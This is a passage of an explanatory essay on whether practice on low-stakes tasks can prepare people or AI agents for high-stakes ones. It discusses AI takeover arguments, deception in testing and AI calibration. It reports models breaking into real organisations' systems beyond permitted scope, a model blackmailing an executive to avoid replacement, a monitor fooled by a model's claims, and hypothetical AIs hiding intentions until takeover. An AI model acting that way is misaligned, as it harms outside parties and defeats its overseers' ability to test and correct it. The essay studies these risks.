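| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
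| Value if it is the only option | 55.5 | 19.7 |

With interest at 10% per period, the organisation does slightly better by developing omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has a higher average payoff. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The organisation can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still develop it if omega fails.

Weitzman's rule gives each option a *reservation price*, the sure reward at which someone would be indifferent between taking that reward and paying to investigate the option. Without interest, the reservation price z satisfies

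cost = average of max(payoff − z, 0).

At an option's reservation price z, the average amount by which the option beats z just covers the cost of looking. The searcher investigates the option with the highest reservation price first and stops once the best payoff so far exceeds every remaining reservation price. With interest included, the reservation price is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The method resembles the Gittins index for slot machines, except that a single look reveals everything about an option.

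Only an option's good outcomes affect its reservation price, because the searcher can discard a bad result. Among options that either succeed or fail and have the same expected net gain, the searcher should first try the one least likely to succeed. This is a strong argument for investigating long shots early, but it depends on the searcher being able to fall back on another option, so an organisation with time for only one technology should choose alpha.

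The case for starting with the hardest or most important problem also depends on being able to survive a failure. Weitzman's formula covers a miner whose only machine may break down after digging out each mine. If one mine holds 10 units of gold and has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, and another holds 100 and has a 50% chance, starting with the safer mine yields an average of 109 units and starting with the richer one yields 105. The miner gets the best average by dividing the gold in each mine by the chance of a breakdown and starting with the mine that has the highest ratio. A restart that could ruin the grid company is like the second mine, so the company has a reason to do its safer work first even if that work teaches it nothing.

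Weitzman assumed that investigating one option reveals nothing about the others. Without that assumption, he thought it plausible that, other things being equal, someone should start with an option whose result is closely related to the rest, because it gives information about all of them. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many searchers who learn in this way. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) found that the best order can also change if people may choose an option without investigating it. The grid company has that choice, because it could use its agent in a blackout without practice.

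### The hardest part at small scale

Testing the hardest part of a task is very different from attempting the whole task. X's projects often start with something small and cheap. In *Introducing The Moonshot Podcast*, Teller (2025) says its engineers have turned restaurant chicken fryers into pressure chambers and built brainwave sensors out of dog toys and toothbrush parts. A Carnegie Mellon University article quotes him as wanting to find a project's "Achilles' heel" at the start, and describes X testing drone delivery by dropping burritos to students and staff at Virginia Tech. Flying a drone to a customer is hard, but little is lost if a burrito delivery fails.

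The grid company could similarly have its agent balance simulated power stations, or a few small generators that supply no customers. That would be a minor task that still tests the hardest part. People who want to practise first mainly want low stakes, and Teller mainly wants high difficulty, so a single exercise can often satisfy both.

Some disagreement remains, because a beginner's failure at the hardest part may show only that the beginner is unprepared. Say there is a 40% chance that an agent can learn to balance the stations at all. If it can, a well-prepared agent will succeed in 90% of trials and an unprepared one in 20%. If a well-prepared agent fails one trial, the chance that the skill is learnable drops to about 6%. If an unprepared agent fails, the chance drops only to about 35%, so a company that gives up then may abandon a good project. The sensible compromise is to practise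 until a failure would be informative, then test the hardest part before polishing anything else.

### Time taken from important problems

Hard problems aren't always important, and the mathematician Richard Hamming was more concerned with importance. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) describes eating lunch with a group of chemists at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, and later which of these they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important. After that he had to find other people to eat with. Months later, one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer, though he hadn't changed his research.

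Hamming's challenge is about *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever else someone could have done with the time. If a team has ten months to solve an important problem and a 5% chance of solving it in each month of work, working on it throughout gives about a 40% chance of success. If the team spends the first three months on smaller problems, its monthly chance afterwards must be just over 7% to give the same result. If that practice makes the team only 20% more effective, the team would have done better to skip it. Starting with easier problems may also reduce skill, since a model that trains on easy programming problems first can end up worse at hard ones.

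But Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to approach it, which ruled out time travel and antigravity. He also warned that famous scientists often stop working on the small problems that grow into large ones. His advice is better understood as a test for choosing small problems than as an argument against all of them. His evidence is mostly his memories of successful colleagues, so it's hard to tell from them how many people chose important problems and made no progress.

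### Whose time is running out

Practice can also delay the benefits of the large task. This matters little for the grid company. If a regional blackout happens once in twenty years, the chance of one in any given month is about 1 in 240, so one more month of practice will rarely leave the region without an agent it needed. Delay does far more harm if people are dying from a problem that the large task would solve.

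*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers an extreme case, in which an advanced civilisation could use the energy of distant stars to support vast numbers of happy people. By Bostrom's most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Even so, someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of permanent failure, such as human extinction, ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

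The answer is different for someone with a *person-affecting* view, who cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Those people can't wait ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts this view and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence could raise that average to about 1,400 by keeping death rates as low as those of healthy twenty-year-olds. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

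That figure depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and he also models people who are more cautious. More importantly, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. If p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

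(1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if this is negative. Take a 50% risk today that falls by a tenth each year. The first three rows below come from this formula. The last two apply the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to the same risk:

| Whose interests count | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 4 months |
| Someone with 40 years left | 9 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13 years |
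| All future generations | About 170 years |
| All future generations, if each year of waiting also carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction from other causes | About 38 years |

Everyone in the table faces the same danger and has the same facts, but their best delays differ because they lose different things by waiting. The best delay also depends on how quickly the risk falls. If it fell by only 1% a year, the person with 40 years left would do best to launch at once, since they would probably die before it had fallen far. If it fell by 90% a year, they should wait less than two years. If medicine were about to cut deaths from ageing without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks a delay of up to 50 years might make sense.

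Bostrom leaves future generations out of the 2026 calculation, though he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view settles the matter. He summarises its practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects researchers to make unusually fast progress in the first weeks or months after they have the real system, because they can examine it directly and use it to help with the work. This is a reason to spend less time practising on weaker systems and more time on the real one. The argument works only if researchers can study the real system without giving it a chance to do the harm they fear.

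### If the agent is very capable

Minor tasks may take a very capable agent almost no time. It might plan a repair crew's week in seconds, and a thousand copies could work on a thousand street faults at once. The argument from opportunity cost is then much weaker, since some copies can practise while others work on the important problem.

Tests that cost less should also come earlier. If the cost of testing part A falls from 10 to 0.01, and the agent's chance of failing it falls from 5% to 0.1%, A's ratio of cost to chance of failure drops from 200 to 10, so A should come before B. But if B is unchanged, the better order saves less than 0.04 out of a total cost of about 40, so the order hardly matters.

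With copies, the company can also run the tests at the same time. *Managing Technology Risk in R&D Project Planning* (Crama, De Reyck and colleagues, 2007) studies this choice for research projects that end when any activity fails. In the original example, testing A and B together always costs 50, while testing B first costs 44 on average. If each test takes a month, testing them together takes one month instead of an average of 1.4. The extra expense of 6 saves an average of 0.4 months, so it is worthwhile if a month's delay costs more than 15.

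A very capable agent may learn little from tasks it nearly always completes, just as a test that almost every agent passes rarely changes a decision. It needs tasks that are hard for it but harmless if it fails, such as simulated blackouts with missing instruments and contradictory alarms. Running more copies of the agent on easy tasks can't make up for this, because every copy shares any fault those tasks can't reveal.

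## The task that matters most cannot be rehearsed

Even in the hardest exercise the company could set its grid agent, a simulated blackout with contradictory alarms, nobody loses power if the agent fails. That is usually why people run exercises, but some writers argue that this difference from a real blackout makes rehearsal untrustworthy for the most important task.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't deal with threats to humanity's survival by trial and error, because after the error nobody would be left to learn from it. The grid company isn't quite in that position, since other companies could study its ruined grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the point to AI in 2022. He doesn't think that making a very powerful AI safe is impossible. He thinks people could work out how in about a hundred years if they could start again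 after every disaster. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point, people will run an AI system that could take control of the world from them if it tried.
2. If it succeeded, they couldn't undo the mistake and try again.
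3. Developers therefore have to make that system safe using what they learned from systems, or in situations, where a takeover wasn't possible.
4. An AI system may behave differently once a takeover is possible.
5. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to predict the difference from theory.

If all five are true, safe practice can't give developers good reason to be confident about the first system that could take over. That system may still turn out to be safe, so takeover doesn't follow from the five alone. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely. Justifying a figure that high requires further premises about what goals AI systems will have.

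### Bob the dictator

Suppose a country is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. It could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be a poor test. The townspeople are watching Bob, and they can beat him up or deny him the real job. He also has no army he could order to intimidate the parliament.

An honest Bob and an ambitious Bob both have good reason to behave well in the town, so good behaviour there hardly distinguishes them. Suppose the country's citizens think there is a 30% chance that Bob would abuse real power. If an honest Bob has a 99% chance of a year without scandal and an ambitious Bob has a 95% chance, one clean year lowers that 30% only to 29%, and ten clean years lower it only to 22%.

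The country might do better to convince Bob that he already has the real job. Developers could similarly make an AI believe that it has a chance to take over, and train it to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that developers can fool, and that the AI they worry about is too capable to be fooled. They also think that being told about a weapon is very different from building one and understanding in detail what it can do.

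With a good enough theory of how the AI thinks, developers could also work out what state it would be in if it had a real chance to take over, then produce that state in the laboratory. But nobody would have tested the theory on an AI that really had that chance. The AI's mind may also change as it becomes more capable, and any successors it builds may think differently again.

### What makes a try critical

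In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that an action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if the action would be disastrous if that assumption were false. Even his sip of bottled water fits this definition, so a critical try is worrying only when failure is reasonably likely.

If a company runs a safety test on an AI in the belief that the AI couldn't escape even if it tried, the test is also a critical try with respect to that belief, however harmless the task.

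Carlsmith mostly discusses the first time that people depend on what an AI chooses to do because they can no longer depend on what it is unable to do. That happens when AI gets a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What could defeat humanity | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Possible, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough compared with each agent |
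| Coordination | Several AI agents working together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AI agents seeking power at around the same time, without working together | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Easier than for the short-term kind, because people have time to respond to each case |

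The timing of failures affects how much people can learn from them. Suppose an AI agent escapes in one country and begins to gather power, and another does the same elsewhere six months later. People might contain the first and use what they learned to stop the second. If both escape in the same week, people may have no time to learn anything, and an escape they could otherwise have recovered from could become part of an irreversible disaster.

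Whether Premise 1 holds therefore depends partly on what people choose to do. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI agent is ever able to take over. He is less hopeful about keeping groups of AIs from having that ability, because defending a computer network against a superintelligent hacker (one far more capable than any person) may require a superintelligent defender, and the two might cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people also get only one real test of any arrangement that relies on several superintelligences to police one another.

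There may also be no sharp line between models that can take over and models that can't, since an AI's chance of success could rise gradually from one model to the next.

### Similar enough to learn from

Carlsmith thinks the moon landing succeeded on the first try because people had already worked on safer tasks that were similar enough to the landing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have reliable tools and strong theories, but think AI researchers have neither. The two sides disagree about how closely the safer tasks must resemble the high-stakes one.

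Every new situation differs from earlier ones in some way, and most of the differences are harmless. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) imagines an AI that could do almost any task better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they never get to test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could also leave fans of three other teams out of its training, then test whether it avoids the button with each group. If it does, they have little reason to worry that it will press the button with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith is also confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although his friend has never had the chance.

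The opportunity to take over the world is a more troubling difference. Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI on inputs where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well on inputs that give it the option to cause a catastrophe. If it behaves well on those, that is some evidence that their methods work, but developers still get only one try at each new kind of dangerous input.

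Several things make the step harder. Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI is behaving well even on safe inputs, perhaps because its work is too complicated for them to judge. Or they may see that it is behaving badly but not know how to correct it. Some inputs, such as a cure for cancer, can't be tested because they don't exist yet. Fewer inputs are safe as the AI becomes more capable, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might be dangerous to talk to at all. Developers also have a limited view of how the AI reaches its decisions.

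Deception would undermine practice the most. Suppose developers had an AI that followed instructions on every safe input, and they somehow knew it wasn't hiding anything. They could give it new freedoms one at a time and study how its behaviour changed, much as they did with the football fans. Carlsmith expects even this to be difficult, because the way an AI behaves with a little power may not show how it would behave with a lot. But if the AI is behaving well in order to reach the dangerous situation, the same experiments will mislead them. Carlsmith notes that very few scientists have to study something that is trying to deceive them.

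He suggests that developers change the AI's abilities and its opportunities at different times. They should make it more capable while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. It is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person will steal from you than whether they will steal after taking a drug that makes them much more intelligent.

Developers can also get from today's models to superintelligence in several steps instead of one. On Carlsmith's picture, each generation of AI has to be safe enough to help make the next one safe. Each step is smaller, but there are more of them. If each had a 98% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be about 82%. The plan depends on earlier generations helping to make later steps safer.

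### One failure or many

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects the idea of a sharp line between before and after. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he writes that AI abilities have grown continuously so far, and that different skills pass human level at different times. Meanwhile, people use AI to strengthen their defences and to study how to control it.

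Barak therefore thinks the story of Bob leaves out most of Bob's career. There will be many generations of Bobs, who will start as interns and go on to manage teams. One may become the real mayor of a town, and another may run a province. For the disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this very unlikely and expects many failures of increasing size, from leaks of private data to serious accidents, long before one that could kill everyone.

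Whether he is right depends on how likely each Bob is to give himself away. As a rough calculation, if twenty generations of Bobs have bad intentions and each independently has a 10% chance of giving himself away, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 1% chance, that falls to 18%.

A physics example from Yudkowsky and Soares partly supports Barak. They imagine that, before anyone has discovered Newton's laws, aliens promise humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten destruction if it fails. Scientists then discover the laws, find that they work superbly, and ask to make the delivery. They would fail, because the laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

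But Newton's laws break down gradually. An object's momentum is 0.5% greater than they predict at a tenth of the speed of light, 15% greater at half that speed, and more than twice as great at nine-tenths. Scientists who could launch faster and faster probes would discover the problem well before the delivery. The example shows an unbridgeable gap only if the scientists have to go straight from the speed of planets to nearly the speed of light.

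Unlike a probe, though, an AI might behave well on minor tasks so that people will trust it with high-stakes ones. In the comments on Barak's essay, Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if developers raise the stakes gradually, they still have to apply lessons from situations where they can survive a failure to one where they can't.

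Another commenter gave a simple model of how steady progress could end in a surprise. In it, an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it won't try until it estimates that chance at 23%. For 22 days, the developers see only a helpful system. If they can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will reveal itself on day 18, when its real chance of success is 18%. That is a terrible risk, but they would probably survive and learn something. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick exposes it only when its real chance is 94%.

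Suppose that an AI with bad intentions can always avoid detection above a certain level of ability, and that taking over requires much more ability than that. Developers could then catch and study only deceivers below that level, and these might be a poor guide to the ones that avoid detection.

Barak doesn't think an AI is likely to behave this patiently. It would have to care only about taking over, and be willing to leave the takeover to a later model. He also expects any tendency to pursue hidden goals to change gradually between generations, and many copies from several companies would each have to avoid detection. But he doesn't predict that everything will go well, because people may see many failures and explain them all away.

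He is probably right that there will be many visible failures, since there have been several already. Whether they help depends on their causes. Developers could study a hundred failures by careless AIs and learn how to make AIs careful, but still learn very little about an AI that is waiting for its opportunity.

### When the consequences turn out to be real

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied several cases in which AI systems were told that everything was simulated, but their actions accidentally had real consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

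The most worrying case involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one decision point, the share of reruns in which the model admitted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its permitted area about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. It reliably gave up its original plan only after it was told outright in a message that it was dealing with the live internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

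An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task.

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the problem. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

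These results could mean that models do harm because they think nothing is real, or that they persuade themselves nothing is real because they want to finish the task. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 did the second. It is cautious about saying the same of the newer models, because they correctly believed they were in a simulation.

Practice may have contributed to the problem. Many of the settings in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and the company suggests this may make them more likely to assume, when unsure, that they are in another simulation. A grid agent that had restored power to thousands of simulated streets might likewise mistake the strange alarms of a real blackout for part of an elaborate exercise.

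### When a model knows it is being tested

Other evidence suggests that models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

Models can often tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they studied, given one record of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

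Another 2025 study that Barak co-authored, by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, found that training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made models more likely to mention that they were being tested, and they broke fewer rules when they mentioned it. So the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

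So models behaved better in some experiments and worse in others when they believed the situation was artificial. One explanation is that a model may behave well because it thinks it is being judged, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use, and developers may not know which.

This supports premise 4 in a general form, but it is weak evidence that AI systems are hiding bad intentions until they can win. None of the models in these studies had a chance to take over anything larger than some computer systems. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done and no goals beyond the exercise. The result closest to Bob's case is small, with Mythos 5 admitting it might be doing real harm in 27% of its answers when told the answer was private, compared with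 13% otherwise.

The incidents also fit much of what Barak predicted. They were more serious than the misbehaviour Anthropic had reported before, they fell far short of a catastrophe, and they led to new tests. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots".

But the incidents also show how easily people can miss a warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the normal range of variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. It also first disclosed the incidents as closer to operational failures, a judgement it later withdrew. One of its automatic monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because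 the monitor also accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, compared with 1% when it could.

### People under very high stakes

High stakes can also change how well someone performs without changing what they want. In 2009 Dan Ariely and colleagues reported an experiment in which people in rural India played games of memory, concentration and physical skill. Those who could win the most, several months' worth of ordinary spending, did worse than those who could win small or medium amounts. In a second experiment, American students got better at pressing keys quickly but worse at adding numbers when they could earn ten times as much. Very high stakes seem to help with effort and hurt careful thinking, though the pattern had exceptions.

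The players had little or no practice at the games, so the results don't show whether practice protects people from pressure. There is also no particular reason to expect an AI to get nervous, but the engineers who supervise the grid agent might. If they catch nine out of ten of its errors on a quiet street, the company shouldn't assume they will do as well during a blackout.

### What would weaken the argument

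The argument depends most on premise 4. Few people would dispute that a permanent takeover leaves no second chance. Keeping power widely spread might prevent any AI from being able to take over, but Carlsmith doubts that this can work indefinitely against groups of very capable AIs. If AI systems behaved the same way whether or not a takeover was possible, developers could learn everything they needed from safe tests, despite their poor theories.

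The possibility that an AI will behave differently is enough to justify caution. To show that disaster is likely, one would also have to show that the change would probably be for the worse and that developers would probably not foresee it. Experiments so far show that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about its situation, and that developers didn't always predict the direction of the change.

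More good behaviour in tests would do little to weaken the premise, because a safe AI and a patient deceiver would both behave well. Successful predictions would be better evidence. Before giving a model a new kind of access, developers could write down how it will behave at first, including in cases where it would gain by misbehaving, and then check. If their predictions kept coming true as models became more capable, they would have some reason to trust the next prediction, and more reason if they could also show that the models hadn't recognised the earlier cases as tests.

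Tools for reading a model's internal workings could help with that, and would also weaken premise 5. Researchers can test these tools on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, where they already know the right answer. For now the tools are limited. Anthropic's gave only weak evidence on whether Mythos 5 believed what it was saying about the simulation.

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's expectations. A commenter who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries said that either of two results would be grounds for more hope, though neither would settle the question. The first is that models almost never fail existing safety tests on tasks within their abilities, and the second is that humans completely understand the smallest version of GPT-2. The first is still some way off, since even Anthropic's newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs in an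 exercise designed to provoke it.

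## Does an agent's knowledge of its own limits carry over to harder problems?

An agent that has never practised for a regional blackout could still avoid disaster by recognising that it would probably fail and leaving the restart to the engineers. To do that, its estimate of its own chances must stay accurate when it moves from street faults to a much harder problem.

### Measuring self-knowledge

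Suppose the grid agent states its chance of success before each of 100 street jobs. These are invented results:

| Stated chance | Jobs | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

If the agent were perfectly calibrated, the first and last columns would match. This agent is overconfident, because it gave itself an average chance of success of 76% but succeeded 67% of the time. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the two columns weighted by the number of jobs, is 9 points.

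The *Brier score* is calculated from each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, averaged over all the forecasts. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so lower is better. The grid agent scores 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

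Only 0.0085 of that 0.21 comes from poor calibration. The rest depends on how well the agent separates jobs it will complete from jobs it will fail. An agent that said 67% before every job would be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.22, slightly worse than the overconfident agent, because it would give successes and failures the same probability. A common measure of separation is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The grid agent's AUROC is 0.67.

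Poor calibration is much easier to repair than an inability to tell which jobs will fail. A company that has the table can read "90%" as 80%, but it still won't know which ten of the fifty jobs at 90% will fail.

### People on harder questions

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what became known as the *hard-easy effect*. They had people answer two-choice questions and say how sure they were of each answer. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people were most overconfident when they did little better than chance, and often became underconfident once they were right more than 80% of the time. When people predicted whether twelve stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident on average. Overconfidence is common on ordinary questions too. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give as a typical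 result that people are right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested whether training or expertise helps people assess probabilities. Their 500 questions asked, for example, which of two cities had more people. They called a question hard if the two numbers being compared were close together, so that difficulty didn't depend on how people answered. People answered 81% of the easy half correctly and 58% of the hard half.

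The psychologists then divided the change in each person's average confidence by the change in their accuracy. The ratio is 1 if a person's confidence falls as much as their accuracy. It averaged 0.37 for untrained people, 0.60 for experts who had studied other people's overconfidence, and only 0.30 for people previously trained in calibration.

The trained group was nevertheless the best calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 67%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected this was luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training tests. They estimated that the trained group's average confidence would match its accuracy on a test where it got 63% right, and the untrained group's would match on a test where it got 78% right. The experts had overcorrected, averaging 68% confidence while getting 75% right.

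The hard-easy effect may not be a special flaw in human psychology. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when it appears and concluded that almost any kind of judge will show it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) favors regression to the mean as the explanation. Someone who can't tell which questions are hard will be about equally confident on all of them, and so too confident on the hard ones. Even if this explanation is right, the grid company's agent would still overrate its chances in a blackout.

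Calibration training carries over to other tasks to some extent. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people up to eleven sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people mainly learned to state lower probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports somewhat more encouraging results. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students who then forecast American football results. However, the forecasts covered a new subject that was not necessarily harder than the training questions.

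Psychologists have also found that calibration and separation need different kinds of practice. Feedback on people's own accuracy reduced their overconfidence without improving separation. Teaching them more about the subject improved separation but made them more overconfident. An agent that studies the grid for a year without checking its own predictions could also become more overconfident.

### Forecasts over decades

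Questions about the distant future are another kind of hard problem, and few people have ever had their answers to them scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that the necessary data may no longer be available when the time comes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, were able to score some because Tetlock had collected precise ones in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. These are the average Brier scores:

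| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always giving the average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always giving the average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The "average rate" rows use hindsight, since nobody knew in 1997 how many borders would change. Even so, the nuclear experts had half the error of that method after 25 years. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the average rate shrank from a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25, and expertise didn't help at any range. So skill at short-range questions carried over to long-range ones on nuclear topics but mostly faded on borders.

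Averaged over the three periods, both groups were well calibrated on both topics, but the nuclear experts were better at telling apart the countries that would declare nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. For countries that did declare them within 25 years, the nuclear experts had given an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from the other group.

The study is small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give them a fair chance. The results also show that a good forecasting record proves little about rare catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the other participants gave 13%. The experts scored better because nobody did, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

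Most forecasters who began with a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, an error that is likely to matter for any long task. If a risk is 1% each year and the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Similarly, an agent that correctly gives itself a 1% chance of error on each switch may badly underestimate its chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred switches.

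### AI models predicting their own success

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed that language models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly, though their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions. Barkan and colleagues later tested this on whole tasks, asking models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

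Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder software tasks, each of which required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
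| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Seeing the finished work didn't make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, though the differences could be due to chance. One model gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure it would know a particular Chromium browser setting. A copy that saw a plausible-looking solution gave it an 82% chance, but the solution failed. Confidence often fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

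Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. For Gemini and Claude, it seemed to lower their confidence estimates more when the work was wrong. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates equally, so a company could have achieved the same result by lowering every estimate by the same amount afterwards.

None of this shows what happens to a given model as tasks get harder. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest models with openly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device:

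| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

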